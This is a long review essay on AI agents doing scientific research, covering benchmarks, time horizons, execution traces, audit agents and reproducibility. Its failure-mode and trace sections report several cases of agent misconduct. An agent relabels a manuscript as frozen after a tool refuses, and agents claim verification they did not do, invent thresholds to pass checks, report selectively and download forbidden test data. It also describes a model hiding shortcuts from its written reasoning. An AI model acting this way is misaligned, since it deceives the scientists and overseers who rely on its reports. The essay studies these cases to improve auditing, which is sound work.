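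This seems to happen because the models' prior knowledge competes with the data. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless label. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the names hidden, the Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could analyse the data well, but often stuck with what they remembered when the analysis contradicted it.

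More capable models may therefore be worse in this respect, because they remember more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, at 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly, but its evidence-grounded accuracy was 31%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without noticing that evidence was missing, and 18 questions are too few to establish a trend. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

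Hiding the gene names also complicates the claim that only new training can fix how agents reason, because this change to the workflow removed most of the problem on reversed data without any change to the model. A research platform could hide names during the analysis and restore them for the interpretation, but while the names were hidden the agent would lose a useful way to spot corrupted data.

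Agents can be limited by imprecise analysis as well as by memory. Zhang and Li also tested agents on four problems in synthetic genetics, where the models had little relevant knowledge to recall. When the data changed, the agents' answers changed with it about as consistently as repeated runs on the same data agreed with each other. But the answers were often wrong, and the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 42%.

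### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Agents are nevertheless completing much longer tasks than they used to. In a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth would be hard to explain if long runs failed mainly for lack of shared scientific tools, because the tasks are largely software work, for which good tools already existed. It suggests that models, and the scaffolds built for them, have become much better at completing long tasks.

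But these horizons describe a 50% success rate, and a laboratory that needed every analysis to be right could not delegate 27-hour tasks on that basis. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. The probability of completing a task of t hours is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/27)

which gives 80% for tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% for tasks of about 24 minutes. This is the formula pⁿ again, with hours in place of steps. It is only an illustration, because real mistakes don't arrive at a constant rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the group publishes no horizon for 99% success: it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar to the trend at 50% and 80%. Even so, a similar growth rate would leave the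 99% horizon far below the headline figure for years.

The length of a horizon is also less certain than its growth, because the people whose times METR uses differ in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

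Real research is messier than a benchmark, and agents' uneven performance on it is hard to capture in a single number of hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own work. According to Udinmwen's summary of the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

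Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam takes an extrapolation of METR's time horizons from other benchmark scores, which gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam uses the same models for both estimates.

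Part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and completes 46% of three-hour tasks, it should complete 80% of 50-minute tasks, which is far longer than 12 minutes. Agents seem to fail many short requests for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context. Naam also considers the objection that some requests at work are impossible. If one in ten were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, but a scientist with a new question often can't know whether the available data will answer it.

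METR's results suggest that models are also weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program has checked. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is harder, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR also found that agents did much worse when their work was scored as a whole than when an automatic test scored it, so even a completed task may need more work from a person.

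### The same scientific tasks with newer models

The clearest evidence that models matter in science comes from a benchmark that tested different models on the same tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 came out in August 2026 as a collaboration between scientists from many fields and the Terminal-Bench team, whose earlier benchmark tests coding agents. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' own work. In one, the agent must use satellite images and a written protocol to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. Each task has its own tests for grading the files the agent produces, and each agent attempts every task three times.

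At the launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, succeeded in 30.0% of attempts. By late October, the best score on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard was 68.1%. The table pairs earlier and later models that ran in the same scaffold.

| Scaffold | Earlier model, score and total cost | Later model, score and total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 (July): 30.0%, $6,990 | Claude Opus 5.5 (September): 63.3%, $4,874 |
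| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 (June): 21.4%, $14,180 | Claude Fable 5.1 (September): 40.0%, $6,250 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol (July): 22.4%, $4,220 | GPT-6 Astra (September): 68.1%, $4,997 |

Weak models caused much of what looked in August like a lack of infrastructure. Within about three months, scores in the same scaffolds doubled or tripled. The scaffolds may have improved a little in that time, but nobody had built a shared scientific platform for these agents.

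The jump somewhat exaggerates the improvement. The Terminal-Bench team calibrated the tasks to be hard for the newest models of the time, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two started at a disadvantage. The gain from Claude Fable 5 to its successor was smaller, though the successor still scored almost twice as high. The team does not list Claude Fable 5 among the models used for calibration. It also released only 70 of 920 proposed tasks. The scores therefore measure how agents do on unusually difficult work that a program can grade, and an agent that scores 30% here might do much better on routine analysis.

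GPT-6 Astra scored 80.4% in the mathematical sciences, 79.2% in Earth sciences, 59.6% in the life sciences and 58.8% in the physical sciences. Each field had so few tasks that only large differences between these scores are meaningful.

The 68.1% score is the share of attempts that succeeded (143 of 210), so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent could solve reliably. The agent tried each of 70 tasks three times. It might have solved 47 tasks all three times, or it might have solved only three tasks all three times and the other 67 twice each. A scientist who wants to delegate a task would like to know which, because the agent is dependable on most of the tasks in the first case and on almost none in the second.

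### How runs go wrong

Scores are little help in understanding what happens inside a failed run. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon team, describes failures across 35 research projects that agents ran on the team's platform, AFS. In one case, the agent was supposed to freeze its manuscript (lock it against later changes), but the freezing tool rejected the request. The agent then saved the manuscript again, labeled as frozen, and wrote in the record that it had done so because of the rejection. Anyone who checked only the label would have thought the manuscript had passed.

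Declaring success without a result is particularly damaging in a long run because later steps build on the claim. The team found an agent that reported meeting 11 of 12 requirements when none of its entries matched the requirements' names. It also found that an agent could write "verified" beside a result without calling the verification tool. The remedy in both cases was to have the software work out the status from the records and ignore the agent's report.

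Another common failure is drift from the plan. In one attempt to automate machine-learning research, agents planned to build a new method that searches a tree of possible actions. When training kept running out of time, they simplified the program step by step until only a standard method remained. Each change got the code running again, but the final program no longer tested the study's original idea. AFS tries to prevent this by comparing an experiment's settings with a frozen plan before anything runs, and it doesn't allow an agent to report a toy version as the original experiment.

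Fabrication is the most serious of these failures. *Research-Native by Construction* cites a benchmark of open-ended research in which 80% of runs produced fabricated or invalid results. The figure does not separate the two, and a bug can make a result invalid without anything being invented. In either case, a paper based on such a run would make claims that its experiment did not support. Whether others can catch this depends on what records they have and how well they can repeat the work.

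Agents can also invent things to pass a check. One validation gate on AFS required every hypothesis to have a numerical threshold for refutation. On a historical topic with nothing to measure, the agent made up a rule that a gap of 20 years would count as refutation and a gap of 30 years as weaker evidence against the hypothesis, and the gate accepted it. Another gate stopped any run with fewer than five citations for its claims. An agent could pass it by scattering five references through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed.

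The IdeaHorizon team says that none of these failures is a "model deficiency". In its view, the scaffold either required behaviour it couldn't verify or verified the wrong thing. This explanation is useful for finding repairs, but it understates the model's role. A careful research assistant whose request to freeze a paper was refused would ask why rather than relabel the file. The freezing failure depended on both the model working around the refusal and the scaffold allowing it.

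For that reason, fixing either the tools or the model can work. AFS aims to prevent an experiment from starting until a frozen plan exists. That is probably more dependable than an instruction in the prompt, which a model under pressure to finish may repeat and then ignore. There is still little evidence for the whole system, because the team reports no benchmark and describes two completed projects only as illustrations. In one of them, an unattended simulation study, the agents compared their hypothesis with an exact solution and refuted it, rather than declaring success too early.

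Such rules work best on errors that a program can detect. Software can confirm that an agent set its threshold before it saw the results, but a historian still has to judge whether a 20-year threshold was sensible.

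## Do execution traces make agents' work checkable?

Software can confirm that an agent set its threshold before it saw the results only if it has a record of both events that the agent can't rewrite. The infrastructure view relies on such records, called execution traces, and Mo wants them to replace scientists' trust in a colleague's reputation. In experiments, traces have helped checkers find many more faults, but checkers still missed some when the evidence was hard to locate.

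### From a log to provenance

A useful trace holds several kinds of information, because checkers ask different questions.

| Recorded item | What a checker can find out |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Whether a person or the agent made a particular choice |
| Model name, version and settings | Which model wrote a response, and whether the model changed during the study |
| Tool calls with inputs, outputs and times | Whether a reported test ran, and what it returned |
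| Code as it stood at each run | Whether the script did what the paper describes |
| Fingerprints of data files | Whether two steps used the same version of a file |
| Software versions and random seeds | What someone would need to run the step again |
| Failed and abandoned branches | How many attempts the agent made before it reported the best one |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, so two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical.

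A raw log lists events in the order they happened, while provenance links a result to the data, code and steps that produced it. Take the invented study of crop pests, and suppose its report gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points between the two kinds of labelling mistake. The log may contain twelve evaluation runs and several versions of the labels, and a reader would have to work out which ones led to that number. Provenance makes the path explicit (name prefixes omitted):

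```
wasDerivedFrom(gap-in-report, results-12)
wasGeneratedBy(results-12, evaluate-12, -)
used(evaluate-12, test-labels-v2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(test-labels-v2, corrupt-labels-3, -)
wasAssociatedWith(corrupt-labels-3, pest-agent, -)
```

The number came from a results file, and the evaluation that produced the file used version 2 of the test labels, which the agent's label-corrupting step had created. This is a serious fault, because the study should corrupt only the training labels and test the program on correct ones. The script would still have run without an error and drawn a clean figure.

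The notation belongs to PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every record from entities, such as files; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which bear some responsibility for what happens. An agent in this sense can be a person, an organisation or a program, so a record can include both a language-model agent and the scientist it acted for.

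PROV does not settle whether one thing influenced another. If an artist mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though both belong to the same activity. Likewise, a record can show that a test result was in a model's prompt, but not that the result affected the model's next decision. This matters because agents often ignore evidence they have gathered, as Ríos-García and colleagues found. The record may also be wrong. *The PROV Data Model*, in the documentation for the prov software for writing such records, explains that PROV captures someone's account of events, and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV.

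Checking an agent's work requires the files as well as the links between them. RO-Crate, a format for packaging research, keeps data and code together with a description that software can read. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *K-Dense BYOK* that it can describe individual computations even when no workflow was planned in advance. This suits agents, which choose their next steps as they go.

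*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover prompts, responses, model settings and tool calls. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Before each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, a program scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice informs the next, so one mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers. An engineer who finds a bad layer can follow the links back to the decision, its prompt and the sensor data, then forward to everything else the decision affected. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The paper demonstrates these searches but doesn't measure how often they lead people to faults.

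### Records for auditors and other agents

If agents write their own records, their false claims go into the records too. Agents on the AFS platform, for example, labelled a manuscript as frozen when it wasn't. K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant from K-Dense, logs the agent's actions automatically and gives the agent no tool for writing to the log. Each line lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the step read or wrote, with their fingerprints. A separate notebook holds the agent's own hypotheses, decisions and observations. If the agent redraws a figure after fixing a bug, the software marks as out of date any older notebook entries that cite the figure.

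Monitoring an agent doesn't always show which step changed a file. When the agent runs a script, the software compares the folder before and after. It labels the link between a step and a file change "observed" if the comparison is clear, and "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change. A link stays "declared" if the only evidence for it is the model's output.

The notebook is also hash-chained. In a typical hash chain, the fingerprint hᵢ of entry eᵢ also covers the fingerprint before it:

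hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. A change to an old entry changes every later fingerprint. But anyone who controls the whole file can alter an entry and recompute the chain, so an auditor also needs a copy of the latest fingerprint from somewhere else, such as a journal's server. The log sits in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's permissions, so a command could presumably alter the log too, even though the agent has no dedicated tool for doing so. AFS, which keeps a hash-chained ledger of its files, also lets each part of the system write only in its own directory.

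A secure record can still be too long to read. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to turn the first agent's reports into a diagram, with a node for each subtask and arrows for the dependencies between them. Across seven studies, 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 arrows were correct. Some of the wrong arrows made independent analyses look like successive steps, which could mislead an auditor.

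Five experts gave the diagrams an average usability rating of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for the raw dialogues, logs and code. This gap is less reliable than it looks because the experts probably judged the raw material relative to the diagrams instead of rating it separately. Each rating of the raw material is exactly 40%, 60% or 80% of the rating for the matching diagram, and one is below the scale's minimum of 1.

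*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) argues for records that agents can read and check directly. It builds on the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a format that keeps abandoned approaches along with claims, code and evidence. Its proposed language, LARA, requires authors to state which evidence supports each claim and which objections count against it. In the paper's example, a new method scores 0.74 and the old one 0.71. The record links the claim that the new method improves accuracy to a specific row in a results table, and it also keeps a failed experiment in which the improvement vanished on different data.

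When the authors enter that failure as an objection, the checker marks the claim of improvement as "defeated". The statement that 0.71 is less than 0.74 remains "justified" because the arithmetic is still correct. Unlike an ordinary log, the checker separates a correct number from the conclusion someone draws from it. But it relies on what the authors declare, so it can't establish that the measurements are accurate or that the formal claim means the same as the sentence in the paper.

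### Four faults that a paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems for four faults. The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the version that got a paper through review at the ICLR workshop. Both had to write programs that learn hidden rules for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that the models could not have seen it in training.

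They first examined how the systems chose benchmarks, the datasets on which a method is tested. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, listed in random order. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Easy datasets made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist's choices when it could see the best earlier score on each dataset, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't.

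Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, the use of test answers during training, by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had not trained on those labels could then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had reached these scores without looking at the test answers, by using only part of the supplied data or generating its own, and it sometimes did not disclose this in its papers.

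To test for metric misuse, the researchers let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which they had made look worse by adding errors. Neither system deliberately picked the one that looked better. But Agent Laboratory reported only one particular measure in all 20 runs when the prompt listed it first, and reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs when the prompt listed it second.

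The evidence for selective reporting was the clearest. A researcher should choose between candidate methods by their results on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished candidates from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the worst candidate by training and validation had the best test score. After the switch, Agent Laboratory picked that candidate 10% of the time, up from 1%, and The AI Scientist picked it 49% of the time, up from 0%. A test score used to select the winner tends to overstate how well the method works on new data, and a reader who sees only the winner can't tell that this happened.

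Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults as a reviewer. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which contained the fault.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
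| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 47.0% to 78.3% and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44.3% to 30.0%. This is a large gain, but the remaining false alarms would still be a burden at a real journal, where most submissions might be free of the fault. If 100 of 1,000 papers had the fault, the model would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three in four flags would be wrong.

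The reviewing model is old, and a newer one would probably do better. But the logs in this experiment recorded some faults with unusual accuracy. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, and logs and code helped most with that fault. The published figures combine the effects of logs and code, so they don't show how much either would have helped alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both.

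### Audit agents and planted errors

A trace can be much easier to search if the system's builders organise it for auditing. DiscoveryAgent, by Queen and colleagues, saves a checkpoint for each query in a tree, with the question, the answer and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. Audit agents, which take no part in the research, can search this tree, rerun an analysis or continue from an earlier state.

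To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections, and did the same with reports by Kosmos and a general coding agent. They scored the auditors by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where precision P is the share of flagged claims that were really altered, and recall R is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged. With DiscoveryAgent's trace, an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.5%. With the report alone, it scored 26.8%, so most of its success came from the trace.

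The auditors did less well with the other systems' traces, even when those traces held the right answer. The altered Kosmos report gave the data's coverage in one band of light as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the obvious summary pointed to. Another alteration lowered the reported rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors caught it, and the correct value was in a notebook's output instead of the main results table. All three auditors of the coding agent missed the removal of a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the trace but scattered across separate experiments.

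These results favour DiscoveryAgent's design, but its builders chose the errors and ran the comparison. The trace also contradicted each altered claim, so auditors could find the errors by comparing the report with the trace. If the original analysis had been wrong, the two would have matched, and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how well auditors find errors in traces, which is different from measuring whether the science is correct.

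In a trial of the audit agents, eight human reviewers each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper describing one of DiscoveryAgent's runs. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. The reviewers with an audit agent found 14 planted errors in total, an average of 3.50 each, and those without one found 1, an average of 0.25. This is the source of the claim that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many valid errors. If the group without audit agents had found one more error, the ratio would have halved, so the trial supports a large benefit but not a particular multiple.

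The audit group reported 33 problems, of which 19 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real errors and others false alarms. The trial doesn't show whether an ordinary coding agent with access only to the paper and code would have helped as much.

The most convincing case involved an error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, with instructions not to download the test data. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round when this happened. The team restored the state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, and reran the research from round 6. Later audits found no further access. Someone who saw only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the download.

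### What stays out of the record

Long runs create too much material for a person to read. Queen and colleagues describe scientists facing millions of lines of logs and code before a decision, so they use agents to search them. Developers also limit what they record to keep the records manageable. K-Dense BYOK does not fingerprint files larger than 512 megabytes, compares at most 20,000 files at each step and stores only a preview of tool inputs longer than 4 kilobytes. It marks the steps that exceed these limits, so an auditor knows that something is missing. But the largest files, such as raw sequencing data, may matter most. A fingerprint also can't restore a file that the agent has overwritten.

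Other gaps are harder to notice. The K-Dense BYOK log does not record software versions, random seeds, or jobs that run on remote machines. It can show that a script changed a file, but not what the script did internally.

A record may also exist without reaching the person who needs it. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for K-Dense, gave the same 20 research prompts to their own system, K-Dense BYOK, and to Claude Science. All 20 sets of files from K-Dense BYOK included a record of the software environment written by the agent, but none of the sets from Claude Science included such a record. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Science keeps this information inside the app, where Brueckner and colleagues didn't check. A referee who receives only the exported files would still lack it.

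There are sometimes good reasons to withhold a trace, because prompts and tool outputs may contain patients' details or a company's unpublished compounds. A hospital could publish cryptographic hashes of its files instead of the files. An approved auditor could later use the hashes to confirm that they had been given the right files, but other readers would have to trust the auditor.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions does not show why the agent took them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but training can make this text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

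In a training run that penalized the model's reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common (passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). If shortcuts also became 26% more common, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

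This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so it doesn't show how often current research agents hide their reasons. Google gives it as an example of why it avoids penalising written reasoning. But even at the start of the run, the model left some shortcuts unmentioned. Scientific publishing could create similar pressure. If journals rejected papers because an agent admitted a shortcut in its reasoning, and developers trained agents on which papers were accepted, agents could learn to keep taking the shortcut without admitting it.

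Auditors can rely more on logs that the agent doesn't write itself. A download of test data will appear in such a log whether or not the agent mentions it.

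## Can the results of agent runs be reproduced?

Even a log that the agent can't edit records only one run. Someone has to repeat some of the work to learn whether the result would be the same again. "Reproducing" a result can mean at least four kinds of repetition, and an agent's work can be reproducible in one sense but not another.

### Replaying, rerunning, reproducing and replicating

Suppose the invented pest study reported a gap of 2.1 percentage points between the two kinds of labelling mistake. To replay the run, a checker executes the saved scripts and tool calls in their original order, without using the model to make any decisions. If the gap is 2.1 points again, the reported number did come from that code. But a script that corrupted the test labels by mistake will corrupt them again, so a matching replay doesn't show that the code is correct.

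To rerun the agent, the checker gives it the original question and lets it start from scratch. The agent might choose a different dataset or a different way of adding mistakes, so a rerun shows how much the answer depends on choices the agent happened to make.

Reproducing a published result means obtaining it again from the same data and methods. A checker can write new code from the paper's description, which may expose a fault that rerunning the original code would repeat. Replication tests the finding with new data, such as photographs of pests from another region. Kosmos reproduced a conclusion about cooled mice from other scientists' measurements, but replicating it would require measuring new mice.

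Replication matters most for learning whether a finding is true, but it is often also the most expensive check. A failed replication is hard to interpret if nobody can replay the original run, because the new photographs might show a different effect or the original number might have come from a bug.

### What changes between runs

A language model writes by sampling. At each step it gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score z, and the software picks candidate i with probability

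pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If an agent is choosing between two datasets with scores of 2 and 1, and T is 1, it picks the first 73% of the time. About one run in four will start with the other dataset, and every later step may differ as a result. At a temperature near zero the model nearly always picks the top candidate. Even then a hosted model can vary, because tiny rounding differences on the server sometimes tip a close choice.

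Researchers usually try to make computations repeatable by using a container to fix the software and a seed to fix a program's random numbers. Neither controls most of what can change when they rerun an agent from scratch.

| What can change | Container | Fixed seed | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in the agent's own scripts | No | Yes, mostly | Repeating the experiment with other seeds |
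| The model's sampling | No | Only if the model's provider supports it | Saving every response; rerunning the agent |
| A model update behind an unchanged name | No | No | A dated model version, or downloaded weights |
| Prompts, including the scaffold's own | Only if stored inside | No | Saving the full text |
| Versions of software libraries | Yes | No | Nothing more, if the container survives |
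| Web pages and online databases | No | No | Saving copies of what the agent read |

A container and fixed seeds are often enough to replay the computation closely. Rerunning the agent itself is harder to control. A laboratory that wants to do this years later is safest with a model whose weights it has downloaded, since a company can change or withdraw a hosted one. But identical reruns aren't always desirable. If an agent picks a poor dataset one time in four, making its sampling deterministic would hide the problem.

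### Four attempts at the same problem

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary on real research problems. The agent had to improve on the best published machine-learning model for a scientific benchmark. It received the paper, code and training data. It had 12 hours and eight powerful GPUs, and worked without human help. A separate agent then scored the result on test data the first agent had not seen.

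The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 once on each of 20 benchmarks, then three more times on six of them. The team also tried a restricted version in which the agent could only tune the existing model's settings.

| Benchmark | Improvement in each of four runs (%) | Tuning only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT: classifying objects that change in the night sky | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.2 |
| DART-Eval: predicting chromatin activity from DNA | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 2.7 |
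| TIDMAD: removing noise from dark-matter data | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub: predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench: finding landforms in images of Mars | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta: predicting power flow in electricity grids | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 4.6 |

The first five gains came from ordinary engineering and were much the same across runs. On Mars-Bench, for example, most of the gain came from swapping in a stronger standard network, and this gain reappeared in every run. But the large gains on PFDelta, which measures how badly a model's predictions violate the balance of power in the grid, depended on building this physical requirement into what the model learns to minimise. The agent found this idea in only two of the four runs.

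These results are too limited to show that agents are reliable at engineering but inconsistent at finding insights. Only one of the six benchmarks depended on an insight, and two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A newer model might also find the insight every time.

Even so, the variation was large enough to change a ranking. The PFDelta figure in the main results came from one of the two good runs. If either of the weaker runs had been used instead, Opus's average improvement across all 20 benchmarks would have dropped from 10.4% to below 9%, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6%. Zhong and colleagues warn against reading their averages as a leaderboard.

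### Reporting more than one run

The usual summary of n runs is their mean, with a 95% confidence interval of

mean ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is about 3.18 for four runs. This gives 5.7% to 6.5% for DART-Eval, which is a fair description. For PFDelta it gives 17% to 79% around a mean of 47.9%, although no run came within 15 points of that mean. With so few runs, a report should simply print every value.

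Even when four runs give similar results, further runs may differ. An outcome that occurs in a third of all runs will be missing from four runs about a fifth of the time.

When The AI Scientist repeats an experiment with different random seeds, the error bars show how much randomness in training affects the score. The agent's choice of dataset, method and analysis stays the same across these repeats, so measuring the effect of those choices requires fresh runs of the agent.

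Zhong and colleagues take the view that the best run is the one that counts for discovery. This makes sense when a separate test can confirm that run's result. But the result is then the best of four runs, and it took four runs' worth of computing. Only half the runs produced a 65% gain, so a laboratory that advertised that gain from one 12-hour run would be overpromising.

Reports should include failed runs too. On seven of the 20 benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first run produced no usable model, so Zhong and colleagues reran it until a run produced one. In one case this took five runs in total. They disclose the reruns and say these probably inflate Gemini's score. Choosing a rule for handling failures before the first run would avoid this problem.

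### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

Agents can also check other people's published work by trying to reproduce it. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 93 papers from 12 research areas, including antennas, optical chips, chemistry, biology and robotics. For each paper, the agent received the text, a description of the experiment to reproduce and the field's specialised software, but no working solution. It had to build the simulation, run it and submit a package that anyone could run with one command.

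The scoring depends on a clean replay. The evaluator deletes the agent's outputs, restores only the package, switches off the network and runs it again. Only files produced by this replay count, so an agent can't get credit for a number it copied from the paper or saved earlier. Each task has a list of criteria, typically about 38, and its score is

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on criterion i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9.

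The best of ten agents, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold, averaged 59.08% and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (13.98%). On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten agents succeeded. The tasks were possible, since an expert had written a private solution to each one and run it under the final limits. The ranking of the leading agents is less reliable, because each agent attempted each task only once and the runner-up reproduced only one fewer paper.

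Agents were better at doing an experiment than at showing that it supported the paper's claim. On average, the ten agents earned 62.73% of the credit for building the model, 61.83% for running it and 42.91% for validation, which covers the final analysis and the numerical support for the claim. Agents scored at least 80% on both building and running the model in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts were full reproductions.

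In one task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both successfully simulated a smartphone with eight antennas and matched several secondary measurements, such as the isolation between antennas. Neither reproduced the central result, the frequencies at which the antennas reflect little power. GPT-6 Astra had recorded a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the model. In another task, a device for coupling light into a chip was supposed to work for both polarisations. GPT-6 Astra's simulations earned full credit for running, but in one of the final ones the coupling for one polarisation was only 0.0474. Wu and colleagues recommend checking a single case before launching the full set of simulations, and that check would have been useful here.

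The median validation score of 40% is too low for grading errors or the strict 90% threshold to explain the shortfall. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the criteria that required scientific judgement, so some individual scores may be wrong. An attempt that scores 88% misses the threshold but may contain most of what a scientist needs.

### Running the original code

Agents look far better in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). The study drew 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and gave agents the original data and code, with identifying details removed. A typical task was to run the analysis and report a particular coefficient.

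Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. These are averages over three runs, in which task accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 58.4% to 65.3% for Codex. Much of Codex's trouble came from missing software packages and from scripts that pointed to folders on the original researcher's computer, while Claude Code fixed all such problems.

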